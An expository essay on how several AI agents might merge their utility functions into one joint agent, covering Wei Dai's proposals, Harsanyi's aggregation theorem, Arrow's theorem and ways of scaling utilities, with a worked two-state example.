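# Merging the utility functions of several AI agents, and what it would do to power between human groups

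## What it means to merge the goals of several AIs

Two or more AI agents merge when they put their resources under one agent that pursues an agreed compromise of their goals. Merging is a theoretical idea, one of several ways AIs might handle conflicting goals. They could also fight, trade, or sign a treaty and monitor each other's compliance. Merging matters partly for political reasons, because advanced AIs act for people, firms and states. If merging turns out to be easy for AIs, the groups they act for will gain a way of combining power that treaties and companies do not offer.

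An AI's principal is the person, firm or state it acts for. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) imagine several principals who consider building or buying a single agent to act for all of them. The agent could be a robot, a corporation or a web-based AI system. In a merger, the principals' AIs build the joint agent, but they still face the problem of how much it should care about each principal.

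### Utility functions

A compromise between goals requires goals in a form that one can combine, and decision theory supplies such a form. A utility function gives a number to each outcome, such that the agent prefers the option with the higher expected number. The expected utility of an act *a* is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome counted in proportion to its probability:

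EU(*a*) = Σ P*ₐ*(*o*) · U(*o*)

Here the sum runs over the outcomes *o*, and P*ₐ*(*o*) is the probability of *o* if the agent does *a*.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Staying dry with an umbrella to carry is worth 5, getting wet 0, and staying dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it 4, so the walker should take it. If the three values were instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes would rank in the same order, but taking the umbrella would have an expected utility of 4 and leaving it 4.4, so the walker should leave it. Choosing under risk therefore requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another, as well as how the outcomes rank.

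Lotteries reveal those distances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The traveller chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery over the other two cities, whose odds are adjusted until the traveller has no preference. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on the traveller's utility scale.

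In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved exactly when this procedure works. Take a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them, including lotteries whose prizes are other lotteries. An agent's preferences must meet four conditions:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
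- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it remains so when the same chance of some third thing C dilutes both.

An agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

The conditions are stronger than they look. Continuity implies that a modest gain can be worth risking any outcome, however terrible, if the chance of that outcome is small enough. Many people deny this about their own death, yet they accept a small risk of death when they cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. Independence describes people's actual choices less well. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people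 often prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The economist Maurice Allais pointed out this pattern in the 1950s, and no utility function fits both choices. Saying that an advanced AI has a utility function therefore assumes that its preferences meet the conditions, and they may not. Even if they do, the theorem does not imply that the function exists anywhere inside the agent as a list of numbers.

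Even when the theorem applies, the zero and the unit of an agent's utility function are arbitrary, as they are on the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. If *u* represents the agent's preferences, so does *au* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*. The traveller's three cities can have utilities of 0, 0.75 and 1, or equally 1, 4 and 5. No single agent's choices depend on which scale is used, but a utility of 10 for Alice and a utility of 10 for Bob have no common measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares them to an A grade in differential equations and an A grade in basket weaving.

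### Two states and three plans

Let A and B be AIs that act for two states. They must settle on one of three plans, P, Q or R, which have these utilities:

| Plan | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0 |
| Q | 8 | 6 |
| R | 0 | 10 |

A and B may also agree on a lottery between plans. The numbers in each column describe one agent's preferences over such lotteries. A is indifferent between Q and a lottery that yields P with probability 80% and R otherwise, and B is indifferent between Q and a lottery that yields R with probability 60% and P otherwise. The numbers can't yet be compared between columns, so we don't know whether A's 8 is more than B's 6.

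Suppose A and B toss a fair coin between P and R. Each then has an expected utility of 5, which is wasteful because both would do better with Q. A plan is Pareto optimal if no change can make it better for one party without making it worse for another. Critch and Russell apply the same definition to an agent's whole policy, so that any other policy that raises one principal's expected utility must lower another's. In the example, P, Q and R are all Pareto optimal, as is every lottery between P and Q or between Q and R. An even chance of P or Q gives A 9 and B 3. Pareto optimality rules out waste but does little to determine how the benefits are divided. It allows P, even though P is certain to give B the worst of the three outcomes.

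What B will accept depends on the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) states the two-party problem using only the disagreement point and a set of utility pairs, one for each feasible agreement. The set is convex because the parties can always randomize. If they can reach two points, they can use a lottery to reach any point on the straight line between them.

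The mathematician John Nash had set up the problem this way a generation earlier. One case he had in mind in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) was trade between two nations conducted by their governments, which is similar to the case of A and B. Because the zero of a utility function is arbitrary, Nash set it at the disagreement point for both parties. Likewise, if A and B fail to agree here, no plan goes ahead and each gets 0. This fixes the zeros but leaves the units arbitrary.

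### Dai's proposal

In 2008, the computer engineer Wei Dai posted *trade or merge?* to SL4, a mailing list about superhuman intelligence and other far-reaching technology. The post begins with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they must pay to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these costs but adds what economists call agency costs, because managers and employees have their own goals and the owners of a larger company must spend more to keep everyone working toward the company's goals.

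Dai observed that two AIs face the same choice, but with different tradeoffs. They could create a third AI that tries to maximize a weighted average of their two utility functions, then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. A weight is the factor by which one party's utility is multiplied in the joint goal. With equal weights, plans P and R each score 5 in the example and Q scores 7, so the third AI would carry out Q. Unlike a company's staff, this AI would have no private goals to keep in check. The original AIs would need to verify only once, while building it, that it will pursue the agreed goal. Dai thought this much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running, which a wary trading partner would want to know.

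Dai conjectured from this that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton, a single agent with no rivals, to get the most out of cooperation. On Dai's account, companies face agency costs as they grow, and without those costs much less would stop AIs from continuing to merge. Minds that cannot hand over to a new agent might rewrite themselves to share one utility function, though Dai noted that this method needs a trusted third party and may stall when only two groups remain.

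The comparison with companies is a good one, but it slightly overstates the benefits of merging. Two AIs that merge still have to bargain once, over the weights given to their goals, and that bargain covers everything they own. The single check of the successor's goal also matters far more than any check in a trading relationship. A trader who discovers a breach can stop delivering, but an AI that has transferred all its assets to a successor with the wrong goal has nothing left to withhold. The advantage Dai describes is real only if the check is very reliable, and the post gave no method for carrying it out.

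In a follow-up two months later, *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Wei Dai (2008) described a different difficulty. In Dai's example, one AI wants paperclips and another wants staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its favourite item, and 0 otherwise. They cannot both succeed, but they can both fail, by fighting or by dividing the universe in half. A successor that maximized the plain sum of their utilities would pursue whichever goal had the better chance, even if the difference were slight, so the AI with the worse odds would refuse to merge. It would accept something close to an even chance for each goal, but an agent that maximizes expected utility never ranks a coin toss above both of its results. Dai concluded that two rational AIs might be willing to merge only into an agent that standard decision theory counts as irrational.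 In Dai's second case, a difference in beliefs led to a similar impasse. The conjecture about a singleton therefore requires both easy verification and a form of joint goal that every party would accept.

In the 2019 post *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai judged it likely that AIs will coordinate more easily than humans can, and on a larger scale, and named merging as one way to do it. One objection is that AIs may have no explicit utility functions to combine, in which case they are no better placed than people. Dai gave two answers in a 2023 discussion under the post *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*. The first was that AIs that improve themselves will probably end up with a stable and explicit statement of their values, because it protects them from drift and manipulation. The second was that AIs without such a statement could still negotiate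 and design a joint successor, a new AI whose values are a compromise between theirs. The second answer would let more kinds of AI merge, but if nobody can write down the original goals, they can't be combined by formula, and it is harder to tell whether the successor's goal is a fair compromise.

### Trade, alliance and copies

In a trade, each party keeps its own goal and its own resources, and gives something up in return for something else. A peace treaty is a trade in this sense, since each side holds back in return for the other doing the same. The blogger Scott Alexander compares trading with merging in a story quoted on the LessWrong page *Values handshakes*. An AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips meets an alien AI that wants thumbtacks. War would waste resources and might leave the winner too weak to face a third party. A treaty could give each of them half the universe.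 If both know that the paperclip AI would have a 60% chance of winning a war, they can instead rewrite themselves as one superintelligence that pursues paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. It could use each resource for whatever it suits best, without needing to trade, and would deal with outsiders as a single agent.

However, an agent with a 60–40 mix of goals may not divide the universe 60–40. Suppose it values each paperclip at 0.6 and each thumbtack at 0.4. If a lump of matter could make equally many of either, the agent always makes paperclips. It makes thumbtacks only from matter that yields more than 1.5 times as many thumbtacks as paperclips. If such matter is rare, the thumbtack AI might have done better with its treaty. Whether both AIs gain more from a merger than from a trade depends on the terms of each deal and the resources available.

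An alliance is looser than a merger, though the two can look alike from outside. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose treating a group as one agent when assuming that it pursues a goal rationally successfully predicts its joint behaviour. The members need not share that goal, or even agree on one. Their main illustration is the actor-critic, a common design for learning systems. The actor chooses actions that the critic predicts will earn a high reward, and the critic adjusts its predictions to match the reward that arrives. Neither part maximizes the reward, yet the pair behaves as if it did. By this test, a close alliance of AIs could count as a single agent while every member keeps its own goal, its own resources and the power to leave. In a merger, the members give up their separate resources. Once A and B have transferred theirs,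 an outsider can still offer A a better deal, but nobody on A's side has any resources to bring to it.

Copies of one model that share a goal from the start do not need to merge their goals, because they have nothing to compromise on and no weights to set. They may still need to coordinate. Suppose two copies do well if both choose the left door, less well if both choose the right, and badly if they separate. If both are heading right, neither gains by switching alone, so they can stay with the worse option even though they share a goal. Jørgensen and colleagues likewise find groups that do not count as one agent when each member merely makes the best response to the others, but do count as one under another notion of rationality. Copies of one model can also have different goals. If two states instruct their copies to serve opposed national interests, the copies are in the same position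 as A and B.

If A and B decide to merge, they need a rule for combining their two utility functions into one, and a common scale for the utilities, which don't already share one. If their beliefs about the world differ, they also have to decide what the joint agent will believe. They have to agree on how much weight each utility function gets, while each AI has reason to exaggerate and to threaten. Then they have to build the agent and verify that it is the one they agreed on. The two states also have to consider what happens to their own power once their AIs have handed it over.

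## The case for a weighted sum of utilities

Dai's proposal assumes that the merged agent should maximize a weighted average of the parties' utilities. The agent could instead maximize the product of the utilities, or the utility of whichever party does worse. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi published a theorem that rules out these alternatives, under assumptions that look mild. Harsanyi was asking how to judge what is good for a society, but the mathematics also applies to a group of AIs.

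### Harsanyi's theorem

Consider several parties, a set of outcomes and all the lotteries over those outcomes. Everyone agrees on the probabilities in each lottery. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, state the theorem with three assumptions:

- Each party's preferences over the lotteries meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, so each party *i* has a utility function *Uᵢ*.
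- The group's preferences over the same lotteries also meet the conditions, so the group has a utility function *U*.
- Pareto indifference: if every party is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

It follows that there are numbers *a*₁, …, *aₙ* and *b* such that

*U* = *a*₁*U*₁ + *a*₂*U*₂ + … + *aₙUₙ* + *b*

The *a*'s are the weights, and *b* is a constant that doesn't affect any choice. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) notes that the theorem fails if the parties use their own subjective probabilities instead of agreed ones, as AIs with different beliefs would.

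Pareto indifference alone allows negative weights. For example, a group that always wanted the opposite of what its only member wanted would satisfy the condition. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, lists stronger conditions that rule this out. If the group finds one lottery at least as good as another whenever every party does, the weights can all be zero or positive. Strong Pareto also requires the group to strictly prefer the first lottery when at least one of those parties strictly prefers it, and then the weights can all be positive.

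The weights are unique, apart from a common factor, if for each party there are two lotteries that differ in value to that party and to nobody else. A and B, the two states' AIs, meet this condition. A is indifferent between plan Q and a lottery with an 80% chance of P and a 20% chance of R, while B values Q at 6 and the lottery at 2. B is indifferent between Q and a lottery with a 60% chance of R and a 40% chance of P, while A values Q at 8 and that lottery at 4. If two AIs had identical utility functions, only the total of their weights would matter, so weights of 1 and 5 would produce the same behaviour as 3 and 3, or even 7 and −1.

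### Why the utilities must add up

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain why utilities are added, using an example with two people and some fruit. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. They compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both a coconut. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Either way, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Both are indifferent between the two tosses, so the group must be too. If two coconuts count as zero for the group, the value of pleasing both people must equal the value of pleasing Ann alone plus the value of pleasing Bob alone.

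This argument assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur together with any outcome for Bob. The philosopher Michael Resnik pointed out in 1983 that Harsanyi's proof relied on the same assumption without stating it. The assumption can fail for AIs whose goals compete for the same matter. For example, no plan open to A and B is worth 10 to both of them.

Later proofs don't need the assumption. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) gives one that uses only simple algebra. Applied to A and B, it starts from the group's three utilities for P, Q and R. The formula has three unknowns (two weights and the constant), so some weighted sum always fits. Pareto indifference therefore places no limit on the group until there is a fourth plan. Let S be worth 5 to A and 5 to B. Both are indifferent between S and a fair coin toss between P and R, so the group's utility for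 S must lie halfway between its utilities for P and R. The weighted sum that fits P, Q and R also puts S halfway between P and R, so it fits S as well. The same reasoning works for any further plan.

Plan S also shows what is wrong with the other compromises. An agent that maximizes the expected utility of whichever party does worse scores S at 5 but P and R at 0, so it also scores a coin toss between P and R at 0. It would choose even a plan worth only 1 to each party over that toss, which is worth 5 to each. Maximizing the expected product of the utilities leads to the same mistake. Someone who values equality for its own sake may accept this result, and Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, notes that such a person has a principled reason to reject the Pareto condition for lotteries. Two AIs that merge for their own gain don't have that reason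 to reject it.

The forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to an AI that serves many people. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is the idea that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly.) The post argues against adding a term for equality, because intuitions about how to distribute goods may not hold for utility. If a second loaf of bread is worth less to someone than the first, that person's utility function already reflects this.

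A group might meet the Pareto conditions only approximately. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proved that if the conditions hold up to some tolerance, the group's utility is never further than half that tolerance from a weighted sum.

### The geometric proof

Harsanyi assumed that the group has coherent preferences of its own, which is a strong assumption about parties that have not yet merged. *More on Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem* (1985) proved his theorem using a straight boundary between convex sets. The forum post *A fungibility theorem* uses the same tool to reach a similar conclusion, but assumes only that the group chooses a Pareto optimal policy from a convex set.

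The horizontal axis shows A's expected utility and the vertical axis shows B's. P is the point (10, 0), Q is (8, 6), R is (0, 10), and failure to agree is (0, 0). Lotteries over these four results fill the quadrilateral they form, so the attainable set is convex.

Every point that is better for both parties than a Pareto optimal point Q lies above Q and to its right, in a region with a square corner at Q. None of these points is attainable, because Q is Pareto optimal. This region and the attainable region are both convex, and a straight line can always separate two convex regions that do not overlap. The line must pass through Q, where the two regions touch.

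The line cannot slope upwards, because it would then cut through the region above and to the right of Q. Its equation therefore has the form

*wx* + (1 − *w*)*y* = *c*

where *x* is A's expected utility, *y* is B's, and *w* is between 0 and 1. Every attainable point lies on or below the line, so none has a higher value of *wx* + (1 − *w*)*y* than Q. In other words, Q maximizes a weighted sum of the two utilities. The same argument works at any other Pareto optimal point, and with more parties a plane replaces the line.

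The proof depends on lotteries. Suppose we could not randomize and had a plan T worth 3 to A and 8 to B. T would be Pareto optimal, since Q is worse for B and R is worse for A, but it would not maximize the weighted sum for any choice of weights. If we can randomize, T is no longer Pareto optimal, because a lottery that gives Q with probability 3/8 and R otherwise is also worth 3 to A but is worth 8.5 to B.

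This result is weaker than Harsanyi's in one respect. It shows that some weights fit the group's choice from a single set of options, but a group that chose repeatedly from different sets might need different weights each time, whereas under Harsanyi's assumptions the same weights apply to every choice. The difference matters little in a merger, because the parties choose only once. They settle on a policy that covers everything the joint agent might encounter, and if that policy is Pareto optimal, one set of weights fits it.

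### Which weights select which plan

Let *w* be A's weight and 1 − *w* be B's. The three plans then have these scores:

- P: 10*w*
- Q: 8*w* + 6(1 − *w*) = 6 + 2*w*
- R: 10(1 − *w*)

Q scores higher than R when *w* is above 1/3, and P scores higher than Q when *w* is above 3/4.

| A's weight | Plan chosen | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | R | 0 | 10 |
| Between 1/3 and 3/4 | Q | 8 | 6 |
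| Above 3/4 | P | 10 | 0 |

With so few plans, most changes in the weights have no effect. Raising A's weight from 0.4 to 0.7 doesn't change the chosen plan, but raising it from 0.32 to 0.34 switches the choice from R, A's worst plan, to Q, which is worth 8 to A. The merged agent is indifferent between Q, R and every lottery between them when A's weight is exactly 1/3, and between P, Q and every lottery between those two when it is exactly 3/4.

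The choice changes more smoothly if the parties can divide something finely. Suppose A and B share a stock of fuel, and a fraction *x* of it is worth 10√*x* to whoever receives it. A gets a fifth of the fuel with a weight of 1/3, half with a weight of 1/2, and four fifths with a weight of 2/3. A gets all the fuel only if B's weight is zero. That division is also Pareto optimal, which is why the geometric result has to allow weights of zero.

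### Diamond's coin

In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond objected to the assumption that a group should maximize expected utility. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) describes his example. A government has one indivisible good and two identical citizens. It can give the good to the first citizen, or toss a fair coin to decide who gets it. If the government gives both citizens equal weight, it is indifferent about who gets the good. Under the independence condition, replacing one result of a lottery with an equally good result does not change the lottery's value. The toss is therefore exactly as good as one in which the first citizen gets the good either way, so the government must be indifferent between tossing the coin and giving the good to the first citizen. Yet many people would think the toss better, because it gives both citizens a fair chance. *Fairness,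 Risk Preferences and Independence* shows that even very weak concerns for fair chances conflict with independence.

Harsanyi replied in 1975, and Segal summarizes two of the counterarguments in *Randomization and fairness axioms and objections*. Tossing a coin does not make the allocation more equal, because one citizen still gets everything and the other nothing. It also does not really relieve the government of a hard decision, since nobody has to obey the coin. A further problem is that a government that prefers tossing a coin to handing over the good directly has the same reason to toss again once the coin has landed, so it might never hand over the good.

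Epstein and Segal call Harsanyi's arguments cogent but defend the preference for a toss. They replace independence with a weaker symmetry condition and require the group to prefer a toss in cases like Diamond's. They prove that the group must then maximize a quadratic function of the parties' expected utilities. One such function is *u*₁ + *u*₂ + *u*₁*u*₂. If the good is worth 1 to whoever gets it, giving it to either citizen scores 1. The toss gives each an expected utility of 1/2 and scores 1.25.

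Diamond's example is close to Dai's case of the two AIs that want paperclips and staples, though those AIs want a coin toss out of self-interest rather than for fairness. A weighted sum can accommodate them if the weights produce an exact tie and the parties specify that the merged agent break ties by lot. But the slightest new evidence about which goal is easier to achieve would end the tie. A more robust arrangement is to draw lots at the start and let the result set the weights. The merged agent then maximizes an ordinary weighted sum and never has to prefer a toss to both of its results. Harsanyi's remark about obeying the coin has a practical application here, because the loser can walk away unless both AIs commit their resources before the draw.

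### Does the sum measure welfare?

The economist Amartya Sen accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but denied that it supports utilitarianism, the view that one should maximize the sum of everyone's well-being. He called the result "primarily a representation theorem". Utilities derived from choices between lotteries need not measure well-being, and the theorem does not show that they do. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give an example in which utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each have the same total well-being as one person with 10 and another with none. But their utilities sum to about 4.5 under the equal division and 3.2 under the unequal one, so a group that adds utilities favours the equal division.

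The economist John Weymark also argued that using a sum is partly a matter of notation. One could record A's preferences between P, Q and R as 100, 64 and 0, the squares of the original numbers, which rank the plans in the same order. The group's goal would then contain the square root of A's number, so it would no longer be a plain weighted sum, but the group would make all the same choices.

Harsanyi's defenders have replied in different ways. Fleurbaey and Mongin imagine an observer who already ranks risk-free outcomes by total well-being, and who extends this ranking to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's assumptions. By Harsanyi's theorem, a weighted sum of people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities also represents the observer's ranking. If people's well-being can vary independently enough, the two sums can give the same ranking only if each person's utility is their well-being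 with a different zero and unit, so utility measures well-being after all. This is a good reply to anyone who already accepts that utilitarians should meet Harsanyi's assumptions when they judge lotteries, but it does not show that the weights should be equal.

Greaves argues instead that "well-being" had no definite scale before decision theory. Nobody had settled what it meant for one gain to be exactly twice another, so Harsanyi was free to define it using lotteries. On this view the dispute is mostly about words. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk concede more to Sen, agreeing that Harsanyi needs a further premise, that one prospect is better for a person than another exactly when it offers more expected well-being. That premise is hard to accept at first sight, because it makes a double-or-nothing gamble on one's well-being as good as keeping what one has.

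AIs that want to gain from a merger can ignore most of this debate. A needs to know which lotteries it would accept in place of others, and its utility function contains exactly that information. A should agree to the same mergers whether or not the function also measures how well A's existence is going. Weymark's point doesn't matter here either, because a change of notation that leaves every choice the same leaves neither party worse off. The Pareto conditions are also easier to defend here than in ethics, because a party that would lose from a joint policy can refuse to join.

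Sen's objection matters again if somebody defends the merger as good for the world, because the sum of two AIs' utilities may have little to do with anyone's well-being. Under Pareto indifference, people outside the merger count only to the extent that one of the parties cares about them.

### The missing weights

Harsanyi's theorem determines only the sign of the weights. Peitler and Schlag add axioms that determine their values, including one that the group's ranking must stay the same if the parties swap preferences. They derive equal weights, with each party's utility scaled so that its best available option counts as 1 and its worst as 0. For A and B, equal weights on this scale select Q. But a state in a much stronger position may see no reason to let its AI accept such symmetry, and a different way of scaling utilities would change what equal weights mean. A can demand a weight above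 3/4, and B can insist that A's weight stay below 1/3, without either violating Harsanyi's conditions.

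## Comparing utilities measured on different scales

With equal weights, the AI that A and B build carries out plan Q, but only because of the units we chose for their utilities. If we multiply all of B's utilities by 10, P is worth 0 to B, Q 60 and R 100. B's preferences don't change, but the sums become 10 for P, 68 for Q and 100 for R, so with equal weights the AI now carries out R, which is worth nothing to A.

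Dividing B's weight by 10 would reverse the change. The merged agent's behaviour depends only on the product of each party's weight and unit, so "equal weights" has no meaning until the parties fix their units. Two AIs could avoid choosing units by bargaining over the products directly. They would still need a common scale if they wanted to call the terms equal, or if their principals wanted to agree on a rule before knowing exactly what their AIs will want.

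### What rankings leave out

The least demanding approach ignores utilities and uses only each party's ranking of the plans. A ranks P first, Q second and R third, and B ranks them the other way round. Suppose Q were worth 1 to each party instead of 8 to A and 6 to B. The rankings would be the same, but Q would be a poor compromise, because a coin toss between P and R is worth 5 to each. Any rule that uses only these rankings gives the same answer in both cases, so its answer must be wrong in at least one.

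Under the Borda count, a voting rule, each party gives a plan one point for every plan it ranks lower. P, Q and R get 2 points each, so they tie whether Q is good or bad. A could break the tie by proposing a fourth plan, P with a little added waste that makes it slightly worse for both parties. P then wins with 4 points, while Q and R get 3 each and the wasteful plan gets 2.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that every rule of this kind has some such defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) considers rules that turn the parties' rankings of some fixed alternatives into one group ranking, and lists five conditions:

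- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- Social ordering: the group's ranking is complete and transitive, though it may contain ties.
- Weak Pareto: if every party strictly prefers one alternative to another, so does the group.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no party whose strict preferences always prevail.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two alternatives depends only on how each party ranks those two.

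If there are more than two alternatives, no rule meets all five conditions. To prove this for two parties, A and B, suppose first that the group ranks two plans level whenever A and B disagree about them. If A ranks three plans in the order P, Q, R and B ranks them R, P, Q, they disagree about P and R and about Q and R. The group must then rank R level with both P and Q. That makes P level with Q, although both parties prefer P to Q.

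The group's ranking must therefore match one party's in at least one conflict. Suppose the group ranks P above Q whenever A prefers P and B prefers Q. Now let A rank the plans P, Q, R and B rank them Q, R, P. The group ranks P above Q because A does, and Q above R because both parties do. It must then rank P above R, although B prefers R. By independence, it does so whenever A prefers P and B prefers R, wherever the two parties place Q. Repeating the step with other pairs shows that the group's ranking matches A's in every conflict, which makes A a dictator.

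Arrow wanted a rule that people could choose before anyone knew their preferences, so he required it to handle every combination of preferences. Two AIs that merge once, and already know each other's rankings, need an answer for only one combination. Arrow's theorem does not rule this out, but the AIs still lack the information to judge whether Q is a good compromise. States that want to settle a rule in advance have a harder problem. Voting is also poorly suited to dividing things up. Sen's Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999), observes that majority voting tends to be thoroughly inconsistent when people share out a cake and each cares only about their own slice.

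### Adding strengths of preference

Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's theorem still holds if every party has a full utility function but nobody can compare utilities between parties. Knowing the strengths of preference that choices between lotteries reveal is therefore not enough on its own to escape the theorem.

The reason is the independence condition, which allows the group to use only the parties' utilities for P and Q when ranking those two plans. A's utilities for P and Q are 10 and 8, and B's are 0 and 6. Changing the zero and unit of each party's scale can turn A's pair into 1 and 0, and B's into 0 and 1. The only information left is that A prefers P and B prefers Q, which we already knew from their rankings.

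Comparisons between parties do avoid the problem, even when they are crude. If we can say which party is better off under each plan, the group can choose the plan under which the worse-off party does best. If we can compare one party's gains with the other's losses, the group can add them up. The table shows the results of applying three rules to the good and bad versions of Q, without lotteries.

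| What the rule uses | Rule | Choice if Q is (8, 6) | Choice if Q is (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings | Borda count | Three-way tie | Three-way tie |
| Comparable levels | Best result for the worse-off party | Q | Q |
| Comparable gains | Equal-weight sum | Q | Tie between P and R |

The weighted sum that Harsanyi's theorem supports requires comparing agents' gains in utility but not their levels of utility, because adding 100 to all of B's utilities doesn't change which option has the highest sum.

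Arrow excluded such comparisons because he thought they had no meaning. He was following the economist Lionel Robbins, who wrote in 1938 that "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind". Sen replies that some comparisons are easy. One can be confident that the emperor Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost, even without an exact exchange rate between their utilities. Approximate comparisons are often enough to settle a decision. In the example, let one unit of B's utility count for *k* units of A's. Q has the highest sum for every *k* between 1/3 and 2, so the parties could all favor Q even if their estimates of *k* differed by almost a factor of six.

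Sen also questions whether utility is the right thing to compare. People who have long been deprived may come to want only what they can get, so their satisfaction hides how little they have. He prefers to compare resources, or what people are able to do with them. A and B could compare what each plan would do for the citizens of their states. These effects may be easier to observe than the strength of an AI's preferences, but each AI would have to accept a measure other than its own goal.

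### Scaling by range and by spread

If no fact gives the parties' utilities a common scale, a convention might. The best known is range scaling, which rescales each party's utilities to run from 0 to 1, as Peitler and Schlag's axioms require. A change of units, such as multiplying B's utilities by 10, then has no effect on the result.

However, range scaling depends on which options are on the list. Suppose A and B add a plan D, worth 0 to A and −90 to B, which neither would choose. B's utilities now run from −90 to 10, so rescaling them to match A's range makes P, Q and R almost equal for B. On a scale from 0 to 10, B's values are 9 for P, 9.6 for Q and 10 for R, while A's remain 10, 8 and 0. The sums are 19, 17.6 and 10, so the joint choice moves from Q to P. B loses influence because it strongly dislikes D, which gives A a reason to insist that D stay on the list. The forum post *Intertheoretic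 utility comparison* states that any scaling rule that always leads to Pareto optimal choices and makes nobody a dictator violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) judge such conventions by whether they give every party an "equal say". They mainly consider a person who is unsure which moral theory is right, but the problem has the same form, with theories in place of parties and degrees of confidence in place of weights. In one of their examples, a murderer comes to Sophie's door, and a lie would save her family. She is 99% confident in a version of utilitarianism whose extremes are ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony, and 1% confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. Range scaling treats the lie as being as bad on the second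 theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first, so Sophie must tell the truth. Similarly, range scaling would give an AI that cared only whether its state kept one treaty far more influence than an AI with finely graded goals.

One proposal is to scale utilities so that each party's have the same variance, the average squared distance from the mean. One argument for this treats a utility function over *n* options as a point in *n*-dimensional space. The utility functions of parties that are indifferent between all the options form a straight line through that space, and these parties have no influence on the group's choice. The distance of a party's utility function from this line can therefore measure the party's influence. This distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the party's utilities, the square root of the variance. Other definitions of distance lead to other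 rules. For example, if distance is the largest difference on any single option, the argument supports range scaling instead.

Their second argument adapts the idea of voting power. It considers how much the group's decisions improve on average, by one party's own standard, when that party gets a tiny amount of extra weight. Under some assumptions of ignorance about the other parties and the decisions to come, this improvement is the same for every party only if the variances are equal. Measuring how likely the extra weight is to change the decision leads instead to a rule that equalizes the average difference between pairs of options. Equalizing variance is the only rule that both arguments can support, though each argument needs a premise that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues defend as natural without proving it.

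Under variance scaling, the choice is still Q when the options are P, Q and R. If D is added and given the same weight as the others, the choice again moves to P. But if D has only one chance in a thousand of being among the options, and the other three are equally likely, the choice remains Q. Range scaling gives D its full effect however unlikely it is. But variance scaling requires the parties to agree on a probability for every option as well as a list of options. The philosophers suggest using the decision-maker's prior over the options it might face, but A and B may hold different priors.

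The parties also can't avoid this by rescaling for each decision. Suppose three AIs have weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. From best to worst, the first ranks three plans Z, Y, X, the second X, Z, Y, and the third Y, X, Z. When there are only two options, any statistical scaling makes every party's preference equally strong, so the side with more total weight wins. The group then chooses Y over X, Z over Y, and X over Z. To avoid such cycles, the parties must fix one scale for everything the merged agent might do, which requires far more knowledge of the possible decisions than anyone is likely to have.

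### Voting over policies

Some rules, such as Nash's solution to the bargaining problem and voting rules, give the same answer whatever units the parties use, but they may still involve comparison. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2020) accepts that social choice is possible without comparing people's welfare, but defends a revised version of the old claim that it requires comparisons. A rule that drops independence of irrelevant alternatives can compare the parties by using the other alternatives as a yardstick.

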